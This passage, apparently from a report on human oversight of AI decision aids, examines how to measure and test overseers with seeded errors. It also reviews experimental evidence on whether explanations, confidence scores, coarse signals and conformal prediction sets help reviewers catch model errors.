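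Participants who saw everything decided correctly about five percentage points more often than those who saw only the overall verdict, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors. They did better because they accepted more of its advice, and most of its advice was right. A manager comparing the two screens by accuracy would choose the fuller one and might wrongly conclude that it helped people to spot errors.

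The difference in d′ between the first and last groups is 0.07. Treating each decision as independent gives a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference could easily be chance. The rise in *c* is 0.25, nearly four times its standard error. The fuller screen clearly raised the threshold, but there is little sign that it improved discrimination.

Every group also did worse than the AI alone. A participant who accepted every verdict would have been right 75% of the time. When overseers are this poor at telling good advice from bad, the most accurate policy is to override the model almost never, and an organisation that adopted this policy would have no working check on the model.

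The researchers had expected the separate verdicts to help most when they conflicted, because a conflict might prompt people to look harder, but showing a conflict changed almost nothing. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants apparently took the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model.

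The participants were amateurs who never learned whether they were right, so their d′ is no guide to what a trained overseer can achieve.

### Setting a test with seeded errors

To calculate an overseer's hit rate, an organisation needs to know which recommendations were wrong. In live work it may find out late or never, and an accurate model makes few errors to test the overseer with. The organisation can avoid both problems by using seeded errors, which are recommendations it knows are wrong and places in the overseer's workload to see whether the overseer catches them.

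The best source of errors for the test is the model's own record of mistakes, because invented errors may be easier to spot or unlike any the model makes. The test should include omissions as well as false alarms, because an overseer may be good at dismissing false alarms but poor at noticing when an alarm is missing. Experts who have not seen the model's recommendations should confirm the right answers. It also makes sense to vary the severity of the errors and score the gravest ones separately, since an overseer could otherwise pass while missing those that would have killed someone.

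A case seeded with an error should look like any other and arrive at an unpredictable time. It is fairer to tell overseers that the organisation seeds errors, as long as they do not know when. If seeded cases arrive in batches or repeat, overseers will learn to recognise them.

The organisation should set the pass mark before the test and base it on the harm a missed error would do. It needs separate marks for catching planted errors and for avoiding false alarms, because an overseer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

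The safest way to test an overseer with planted recommendations is to use closed cases with known outcomes, presented as if they were new. This works for an X-ray image or a loan file, but less well where the overseer would normally speak to the patient or applicant. If the organisation instead changes the recommendation on a live case, its software must hold the overseer's decision, reveal the change and show the real recommendation before anyone acts. The organisation should leave out urgent cases, since even a short delay could do harm.

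### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose a hospital plants errors to test a reviewer and wants to be 95% confident that the reviewer catches at least 80% of errors. A reviewer who catches exactly 80% has a 0.8ⁿ chance of catching *n* planted errors in a row, which is 5.5% for 13 errors and 4.4% for 14. The reviewer therefore has to catch 14 out of 14. If the hospital allows two misses, it needs 30 planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 80% would miss two or fewer of 30 only 4.4% of the time.

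Both tests are good at keeping out weak reviewers, but they also fail many competent ones.

| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the reviewer catches 80% | If the reviewer catches 90% | If the reviewer catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 23% | 49% |
| 22 | 1 | 4.8% | 34% | 70% |
| 30 | 2 | 4.4% | 41% | 81% |
| 100 | 13 | 4.7% | 88% | over 99% |

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors, well above the standard, would fail the 14-seed test about three times in four. A hospital that dismissed everyone who failed would therefore lose many good reviewers. Allowing unlimited retakes would eventually let weak reviewers pass. Someone who catches exactly 80% of errors, for example, has about a 20% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The short test is more suitable for choosing which reviewers to assess further than for deciding whom to dismiss.

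False alarms take more cases to measure because the acceptable rate is low. In the break-even example, an overseer of a 95% accurate model could override no more than about 2.4% of its correct recommendations. To show with 95% confidence that an overseer stays below that rate, the hospital would need them to review about 125 correct recommendations without overriding any. For a 99% accurate model, where the limit was 0.45%, it would need about 660. Ordinary work supplies plenty of correct recommendations, but someone has to confirm that they were correct.

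### The precedent in airport security

Airport security has used hidden tests in live work for years. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and explosives, which they rarely find. A technique called threat image projection inserts a fictional threat, such as a gun, into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. It can also show the screener a complete image of a bag that contains a threat.

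European Union rules adopted in 2015 require such a system to place threats at varying positions in the image and give the screener no hint that one is coming. Screeners log in with a unique identifier, and the system keeps each person's results for at least 12 months. It must also be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same complete bag image twice in 12 months. National authorities must check that the images are realistic and up to date.

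The system tells screeners immediately after a fictional threat whether they caught it, and shows the image again. It also displays a message when a screener reports a threat in an image that had no fictional one. Without that message, a screener used to tests might dismiss a real weapon as another test. A hospital or bank that seeds errors into a model's recommendations likewise needs to tell overseers immediately when they have objected to a real recommendation.

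Besides using projection, the rules require screeners who operate X-ray equipment to pass a standardised image interpretation test before they start work. Screeners must be recertified at least every three years, through both that test and an evaluation of their performance on the job. They also need continuing training, either through at least six hours of image training and testing every six months or through projection during live work, with a library of at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles. A screener who is not recertified within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, is no longer allowed to do the job. A 2025 European Union amendment dealt with the training and certification of security staff, so some of these requirements may have changed.

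Combining off-the-job tests with live seeding is useful for oversight of a model. The tests can include enough errors to measure how well a person tells good advice from bad, and the seeding shows whether the person uses that ability during a normal shift. The rules themselves are not evidence that projection makes screeners better at finding real threats.

### Why people miss rare errors

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and signal detection theory offers one explanation. An overseer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should require more doubt before overriding a model that is nearly always right, because most of the doubts will turn out to be unfounded. For yes-or-no recommendations, the most accurate threshold is:

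*c* = ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] / d′

Here *a* is the model's accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows results for an overseer with a d′ of 2 who always uses the most accurate threshold.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Most accurate threshold (*c*) | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
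| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

The overseer's ability is the same in every row. Real overseers do not calculate thresholds, and their behaviour may change less than this, but they are pushed in the same direction. Even a careful, skilled overseer can miss most rare errors by trying to be right as often as possible.

An organisation can counter this by telling overseers how much worse it is to miss an error than to raise a false alarm. If a missed error is 20 times as bad, the best threshold in the bottom row falls from 2.30 to 0.80. The same overseer would then catch 58% of errors and override 3.6% of correct recommendations.

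When wrong recommendations are rare, an overseer may also become less able to tell them from right ones. Someone who checks hundreds of recommendations and finds nothing wrong has little reason to keep checking thoroughly, and an overseer cannot tell the two apart without looking at the evidence. A lower threshold for challenging recommendations would not solve that problem.

For both reasons, a test in which half the recommendations are wrong can badly overstate the share of errors a person will catch at work. The overseer in the table would catch 84% of errors in such a test and 10% in a job where 1% of recommendations are wrong. The examiner should therefore report d′ and *c* as well as the hit rate, and expect *c* to rise when errors become rarer.

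Testing at a realistic rate is slow. If 2% of an overseer's cases contain a seeded error, it takes 1,500 cases to deliver 30 of them, or nine months for the pharmacist who reviews 2,000 doses a year. Unlike an occasional test, permanent seeding keeps errors more common in the overseer's experience, which gives the overseer a reason to keep looking and to override on less doubt. Overseers who cannot tell seeded errors from real ones should catch more of the real ones too. However, permanent seeding adds work and probably causes more false alarms.

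### What seeded errors cannot test

An organisation can only seed errors that someone has thought of. A model may fail in a new way after an update or when it meets a new kind of patient, and a perfect score on last year's mistakes is weak evidence that the overseer would catch the new failure. The people who choose the seeds may also share the overseer's blind spots. To reduce this problem, an organisation can ask outsiders to choose some of the seeds and test the overseer on some types of error that were left out of training.

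Some failures do not show up in any single case. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where one group discussed software that matches applicants to jobs. The group distinguished the risk of a bad individual match from the risk of discrimination that builds up over many matches. A reviewer could judge every seeded match correctly and still not notice that the model ranks women slightly too low, so someone has to look for that in the combined results.

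Unfairness is hard to seed even in individual cases, because people disagree about what counts as unfair. Langer and colleagues point out in their paper on signal detection that anyone measuring how well people detect unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. The reviewer's score then depends partly on whether they share that standard.

An organisation also learns little from seeding about whether its overseers have the power to act. The software reveals a seed as soon as the overseer has responded, so the overseer never has to defend the override to a senior colleague or explain a delay. An overseer who catches every seed might still back down when a real objection is unwelcome.

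The only way to find errors that nobody anticipated is to check real decisions, including accepted recommendations. An organisation can have an expert re-examine a random sample of accepted cases without seeing the model's answer. This is expensive and finds few errors. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and the overseer catches half of its errors, about five in every 1,000 accepted recommendations will be wrong. Five errors are too few to grade one overseer, but they may include a kind of mistake that no one had thought to seed. If overseers catch 90% of seeded errors but only half of the real errors found through audits and complaints, the seeded errors are probably too easy.

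## Do explanations help overseers catch errors?

In most experiments, explanations either made no clear difference or made people readier to accept a model's recommendations in general, including wrong ones. They helped people catch errors mainly when they contained something a person could quickly check. An organisation whose overseers miss too many errors may ask for a model that explains its recommendations, on the theory that a reviewer who sees the reasons will notice when they are bad. US rules for some medical software rest partly on the same idea, since one criterion is whether clinicians can review the basis of the software's advice.

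### What an overseer may see

A model that reads chest X-rays may come with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced its answer. Software that classifies text often highlights the most influential words. A lending model may list feature weights, which show how much each fact about an applicant, such as income or missed payments, pushed the model towards approval or rejection. A language model can write out reasoning and cite sources, usually as links.

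Heatmaps and feature weights describe the model's behaviour, often only approximately. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a critique of such methods, calls an explanation faithful to the degree that it represents what the model computed. A language model's written reasoning is an argument that an answer is correct, and may have little to do with how the model produced it. Yet nine of the 16 people observed using ChatGPT in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) took its reasons as a more or less accurate account of how it had reached its answer.

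An overseer can catch errors by judging a model's explanations only if wrong recommendations come with worse reasons and the overseer can tell that they are worse. Neither is certain. Raees and Papangelis point out that a model can give a wrong explanation for a right answer, or the reverse.

### More agreement, right or wrong

By 2020 several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in each of these studies the model alone did better than people using it. In one, people answering questions about nutrition were 46% accurate alone and 74% accurate with the model, which scored 75% by itself. They could have improved that much by accepting nearly all of the model's answers, so the result doesn't show that they recognised any of its errors.

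Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions like those used in US law school admissions. The model was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

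On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence score, and 88% when the model also highlighted the phrases behind its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

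The book reviews were an exception, where explanations raised accuracy by about 5% on the cases the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because people working alone found most of those cases easy. If so, participants could compare the highlighted phrases with their own reading of the review and see that the model was wrong.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. For some participants, one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, but accuracy did not significantly improve. The team also tried showing the case for two different answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their final decisions were no more accurate. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked version of these explanations still called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those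 who saw only a confidence score. An organisation that chose explanations by asking its reviewers what they found useful could easily choose ones that don't help them catch more errors.

That study's participants were online workers, but trained people can respond in the same way. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 advised them and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, tutors who saw only its verdict answered incorrectly 66% of the time, compared with 75% for tutors who also saw written reasoning. Without any advice, tutors got 52% of these cases wrong. Across both groups, written reasoning increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, while highlighted words had no significant effect on overreliance. Neither significantly changed overall accuracy.

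Tutors spent about 10 seconds on each case when they saw written reasoning, compared with 6 seconds when they saw only a verdict. They presumably spent the extra time reading the reasoning, but it did not help them find the errors. A manager who saw reviewers taking longer might wrongly conclude that they were checking more carefully.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps could protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without help, three with predictions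 from a standard model and three with predictions from the biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions.

Without help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The standard model with heatmaps raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, the biased models lowered accuracy more than the standard ones raised it. The heatmaps did not significantly reduce this harm.

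In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating. A heatmap communicates very little. If it highlights an area outside the lungs, the doctor has a reason to be suspicious. If it highlights the lower left lung, the doctor learns that the model responded to something there, but not whether it is pneumonia. To find out, the doctor has to read the X-ray, which is the original task.

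*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which heatmaps also added little. The surgeons read 25 brain scans and were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heatmaps as easy to understand and trustworthy but did not use them to make decisions. Those ratings measure how much clinicians like heatmaps, which the studies of tutors and beer reviews suggest is a poor guide to whether they catch errors.

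### Written reasoning and cited sources

After watching people use ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment that separated the effect of reasons from the effect of sources. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta, and half of those answers were wrong. The researchers had prepared the answers in 2024 with real AI products. Each answer came with a paragraph of reasons, three links, both or neither.

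| What participants saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Discrimination (d′) | Override threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| With reasons | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| With sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| With both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The last two columns come from applying the signal detection formulas to the pooled rates. Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones.

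Adding reasons made people more reluctant to depart from the model's answer, with little sign that they could better tell when it was wrong. The threshold rose by 0.25, about three times the standard error if every decision is independent, while discrimination changed by only about one standard error, which could easily be chance. Adding sources barely moved the threshold but raised discrimination by 0.48, again about three standard errors. One explanation, offered in the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), is that sources make an answer easier to check, while reasons may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

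However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the model was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Clicking may not have caused the whole difference, because people who click may be more careful. The researchers found that the sources were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate. Links to invented or irrelevant pages could make things worse by giving an answer undeserved credibility.

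Which format is best depends on the goal of oversight. Suppose people behaved as they did in this experiment but the model was right 95% of the time. They would make the right decision in about 77% of cases with both reasons and sources, and in about 71% with sources alone. But they would catch 32% of the model's errors with sources alone and only 23% with both. An organisation that wants someone to stop rare, grave errors might therefore do better to leave the reasons out. (On either screen, these particular people would lower the model's accuracy.)

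Explanations did help when they visibly contradicted themselves. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. In one of them, the model answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. The contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers. An organisation also cannot count on this cue lasting, since a better model will probably contradict itself less often and may still be wrong.

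### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

If people skip checking because it takes effort, an explanation that makes checking easy should help more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), in five studies with 731 participants in total. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a line through the maze to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

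In small mazes, a line showing the model's suggested route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit, presumably because solving the maze was about as easy as checking the line. The researchers had expected the line to help in medium-sized mazes but found no clear effect. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, solving the maze took much more work than following the line, and people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits.

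The researchers then gave other participants the same path in words ("left, left, up, right"). These people accepted more wrong exits than those who saw the line, and did no better than people with no explanation at all. The words gave the same information as the line but were much harder to match to the maze. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one.

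Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, and many earlier experiments had used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task itself. This is encouraging for designers of review screens, but a maze is an unusually easy test because every wrong suggestion came with a definite flaw that anyone could recognise on sight. Even a specialist may find no such flaw in the reasons given for a wrong diagnosis.

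### Selective overrides in lending

An overseer can't check a loan recommendation against the outcome, because nobody knows on the day of the decision whether the applicant will repay. Explanations can still help. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information, and only some saw the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and algorithm together made better decisions than either made alone.

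Lu said in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that evaluators who saw the reasons did not override the algorithm much more often, but their overrides were more selective and more likely to improve the decision. The collaboration reduced the number of good applicants rejected without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. In signal detection terms, this looks like a gain in discrimination, which written reasoning did not clearly produce in Kim's experiment.

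The useful overrides came mainly when the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. For example, it might list an applicant's steady salary as a reason to approve and unstable income as a reason to reject. An evaluator can see that something is wrong without knowing whether the applicant will repay, and can check the file to find out what. Evaluators also overrode the algorithm because they judged applicants differently from it, but Wang and colleagues found that these differences did not add to the value of working together, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

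*1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports an experiment at a large Asian microloan company in which evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both the model's explanations and a lot of information about the applicant. A lender that shows its staff the explanations but hides most of the applicant's file to save time may therefore lose much of the benefit.

### What the useful explanations have in common

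*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation. Fok and Weld compare solving a maze to problems in computer science, such as sudoku, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On their account, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to the model's inner workings. A faithful list of feature weights may help an engineer fix the model, but it does not show a judge whether a particular defendant will reoffend.

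The evidence offered for the argument is a set of 29 results from earlier experiments, sorted by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, where the explanation did not let people verify the answer, people working with the AI outperformed both in only three, and in all three they also did so without the explanation.

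The neatness of this pattern is suspect because Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and could see the published results when they did. The lending experiment also fits poorly with a strict reading of their theory, since no explanation could have verified that a borrower would repay. But they allow for degrees of verification, and a slightly looser version of the theory fits nearly all the evidence: an explanation helps when the overseer can check it against something else, and otherwise mostly persuades.

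| Explanation | What an overseer can check | What they still do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap on an X-ray | Whether the model responded to a relevant part of the image | Whether the disease is there |
| Feature weights for a loan | Whether the facts match the file and the reasons fit together | Whether the applicant will repay |
| Written reasoning | Whether each step follows, given enough time and knowledge | Whether the model left out something important |
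| Cited source | Whether it exists and supports the claim | Whether the source itself is right |
| Line through a maze | Whether it crosses a wall | If it does, which exit is right |

Even in the maze, a line through a wall shows only that the reasons are bad, and the overseer still has to find the right answer. Finding no flaw is weaker evidence that a recommendation is right than it may seem when the overseer can only check it against more output from the same model. In the used-car experiment, people became more willing to accept wrong advice when they saw that two of the model's verdicts agreed.

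### A mixed record

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, in which explanations were only one of many kinds of help tested. They counted seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Explanations based on examples or features are in the "no effect" group. The positive group includes second opinions, procedures that make people think before accepting the AI's advice, and one form of explanation, which they call deductive.

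This tally is only a rough guide. It counts small and large studies equally, and its list of "interventions" includes task difficulty, which is a condition people work under, not a form of help. The maze experiments appear in both the positive and negative groups because people relied on the AI more appropriately when checking took less effort and less appropriately when the mazes were harder. The tally still makes it hard to defend a policy of adding explanations and assuming they work.

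### What to ask before giving a reviewer an explanation

Suppliers tend to demonstrate explanations on cases the model got right, so the organisation should also ask for the explanations the model gave for recommendations known to be wrong. It should mix these with explanations of correct recommendations and give them all to a subject expert who has plenty of time. If the expert cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, a busy reviewer is unlikely to either.

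It should then ask what the reviewer will check the explanation against, and how long that takes. A claim about a patient's kidney function is easy to check if the latest blood test is on the same screen, and hard if the reviewer has to open another system. Checking should take clearly less time than deciding the case from scratch. Most of Kim's participants never opened a link, so it is probably better to show the relevant passage of a source than to link to the whole document, although the experiment did not test this.

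An organisation can test whether the explanation helps its own reviewers catch errors by seeding their cases with recommendations it knows are wrong. It can give reviewers the same kinds of case with and without the explanation, then compare how often they override wrong recommendations and how often they override right ones. Reviewers' opinions and overall accuracy don't show whether the explanation helps them catch errors. A casual trial would include too few cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught, the organisation would need about 170 seeded errors with the explanation and 170 without, in total across all reviewers.

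The test can also include false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test for clinicians who set insulin doses with a model's help. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the model's reasons so that each factor had the wrong weight. Experts confirmed that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense, and the clinicians saw them without warning. An organisation can run the same test with closed cases. If its reviewers accept recommendations as readily with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they are not using the reasons to check the model.

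## Do displays of uncertainty help?

Explanations mainly help when an overseer can check them against something else, which is often impossible. Some systems instead show how likely each recommendation is to be wrong, so that the overseer can concentrate on the doubtful ones. In most experiments, these displays changed how many recommendations people accepted, but there was much less evidence that they made people better at identifying the wrong ones.

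### What each display shows

| Display | Example | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "Pneumonia: 80%" | How likely the model is to be right, if the score is accurate |
| Coarse band | "Repayment score above 50" | Which side of a cut-off the score is on |
| Set of possible answers | "Disease B or D" | Which answers remain plausible at a chosen error rate |
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but it seems..." | That the answer is doubtful, but not how doubtful |
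| Highlighted words | A dose shown in red | Which part of the answer to check |
| Refusal to recommend | "No recommendation" | That the model's confidence fell below a limit |

A refusal can be seen as an extreme case of offering a set of possible answers. Under the rule in *Careful Judge* (2026), the model gives a single answer when its confidence is above a limit. Otherwise the set contains every possible answer, and a person decides.

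### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of recommendations that turn out to be right. The table compares two imaginary models that each make 1,000 recommendations.

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right, calibrated model | Right, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 (95%) | 450 (75%) |
| 80% | 250 | 200 (80%) | 160 (64%) |
| 60% | 150 | 90 (60%) | 81 (54%) |

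A calibrated score can still fail to help an overseer decide which recommendations to check. A model that is right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it attached "80%" to every recommendation. The scores in the table are more useful because they vary. The 150 recommendations marked 60% contain 60 of the calibrated model's 140 errors. Someone who knew nothing about the subject could flag all 150 and catch 43% of the errors while flagging only about 10% of the correct recommendations, which is a d′ of about 1.1.

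The overseer should check the flagged recommendations rather than automatically override them, because most are right and reversing them all would lower accuracy. The display also does not flag the 30 errors marked 95%, and may discourage the overseer from looking for them.

A confidence score can be calibrated on average but wrong for a particular kind of case. Suppose 90% of the recommendations that a model scores at 95% confidence concern common conditions, where it is right 97% of the time, and the rest concern rare ones, where it is right 77% of the time. The average is still 95%, but a doctor who relies on that score for a rare condition will trust the model too much.

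An organisation can check a model's calibration on past cases with known outcomes, and a few dozen are enough to reveal a serious fault. Among 40 recommendations marked 95% confident, a calibrated model would get about 38 right, while a model that was only 75% accurate would get about 30.

This check is especially important for language models. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that these models tend to give confident, fluent answers and cannot reliably express uncertainty. The studies they cite for this are from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may do better, so a buyer should ask for figures on the model it is buying.

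### How to use a score

Suppose a reviewer who is right 85% of the time disagrees with a model on a yes-or-no question, and the model's stated confidence is 95%. Exactly one of them is right. If the score is accurate and their errors are independent, the two possibilities have these probabilities:

- Model right, reviewer wrong: 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25%
- Model wrong, reviewer right: 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%

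Suppose a reviewer answers 85% of two-option questions correctly, and a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If their errors are independent, then when the model is 95% confident, they disagree in 18.5% of cases. The model is right in about 77% of those disagreements, so the reviewer should give way. When the model is 60% confident, the reviewer is right in about 79% of disagreements and should override it.

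The calculation depends on the score being accurate. If the model is right only 75% of the time when it shows "95%", the reviewer's answer is about 65% likely to be right, and a reviewer who trusted the display would give up the better answer.

The benefit of displaying uncertainty also depends on the model and the reviewer making independent errors, which is unlikely when the same cases are hard for both. Suppose the reviewer is right 85% of the time overall but only 65% of the time on cases where the model's stated confidence is 60%. When they disagree on one of those cases, the reviewer has only about a 55% chance of being right.

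People consider their own confidence when deciding whether to accept advice, but this doesn't always help them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each additional point of confidence participants had in their first answer lowered their odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. The researchers had told them that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time. Even after seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time, so many were probably too attached to their own answers.

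### Better-calibrated trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores on 72 online workers. Participants read facts about a person from US census data, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 people, choosing each time between their own prediction and the model's. Half the participants saw a confidence score, given as the number of times out of ten the model was right on similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated.

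Participants used the confidence scores sensibly, switching to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the scores, people switched about equally often whatever the model's confidence. However, seeing the scores did not make participants' final decisions more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the participants and the model found the same cases difficult. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. When its confidence was high, people seldom disagreed with it, so they had little to gain from deferring. When its confidence was low, they had no better answer. The researchers also told some participants that they had a useful fact the model lacked, the person's marital status, but this made no significant difference. With only 36 people in each half of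 the experiment, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

### Loan specialists and a coarser signal

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 US loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications. The specialists earned ten cents for each correct decision. Each made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order.

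The specialists were right about 68% of the time without AI and 70% when they saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they saw only whether the estimate was above or below 50, they were right 74% of the time and decided about 7% faster than with the full estimate. Cut-offs of 30 and 70 did not help; the specialists were right 69% and 67% of the time, respectively.

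A less informative signal can improve decisions when people give their own impressions too much weight. A specialist who dislikes an application may deny it despite an estimate of 55. If the screen shows only "above 50", that applicant looks the same as one with an estimate of 90, and the specialist is more likely to approve.

This worked because following the model was the best policy. The model alone would have been right 82% of the time, and adding the specialists' judgments to its estimate did not help to predict repayment. The specialists saw only a few facts about each applicant, and the model had all of them. They could do better just by following the model more closely, so the result is not evidence that they became better at recognising its errors.

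A reviewer with independent knowledge could do worse with the same display. The reviewer in the earlier example should override the model at 60% and defer to it at 95%, but could not tell those cases apart if both appeared as "above 50". A lender whose staff interview applicants or see documents the model lacks should test both displays before hiding the score. It should also choose a cut-off that reflects its own costs. Dreyfuss and Hoong rewarded correct approvals and correct denials equally, but a real default may cost far more than a lost customer.

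The specialists also differed in how willing they were to follow the model. Men gained nearly four times as much from AI as women did, although the two groups did about equally well without it. A statistical model fitted to the specialists' past decisions predicted that setting the best cut-off for each person would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points, on average.

### Sets of possible answers

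Conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of one. The developer first runs the model on cases with known answers and records how poorly it rated each right answer. The developer then sets a limit that, for example, 90% of the right answers meet. In a new case, the overseer sees every answer that meets the limit. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time:

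P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate the developer has chosen, in this case 10%. A lower error rate requires larger sets. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a set that narrows a diagnosis to disease B or D at 95% confidence. At 100%, the set would list every disease and be useless.

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for a particular kind of patient. The set also leaves the doctor to choose between B and D without showing which is more likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a set is not fully defined. The doctor can put a calibrated probability directly into the calculation above.

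In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), 450 people identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. For each task, one group had no help, one always saw the model's top three answers, and one saw conformal sets. The researchers matched the two kinds of set to contain the right answer about equally often. On all three tasks, people did best with conformal sets, which averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

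The benefit was largest when the set contained a single answer, which is in effect an ordinary recommendation. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was still more accurate than people with sets. On the emotion task, the model was right 67% of the time, compared with 59% for people with conformal sets.

People chose an answer from outside the set about as often as the set was expected to be wrong. On the photographs, for example, they chose from the set 95% of the time, and its stated coverage was 94%. Like an override rate, this match does not show that people chose outside the set when it was wrong.

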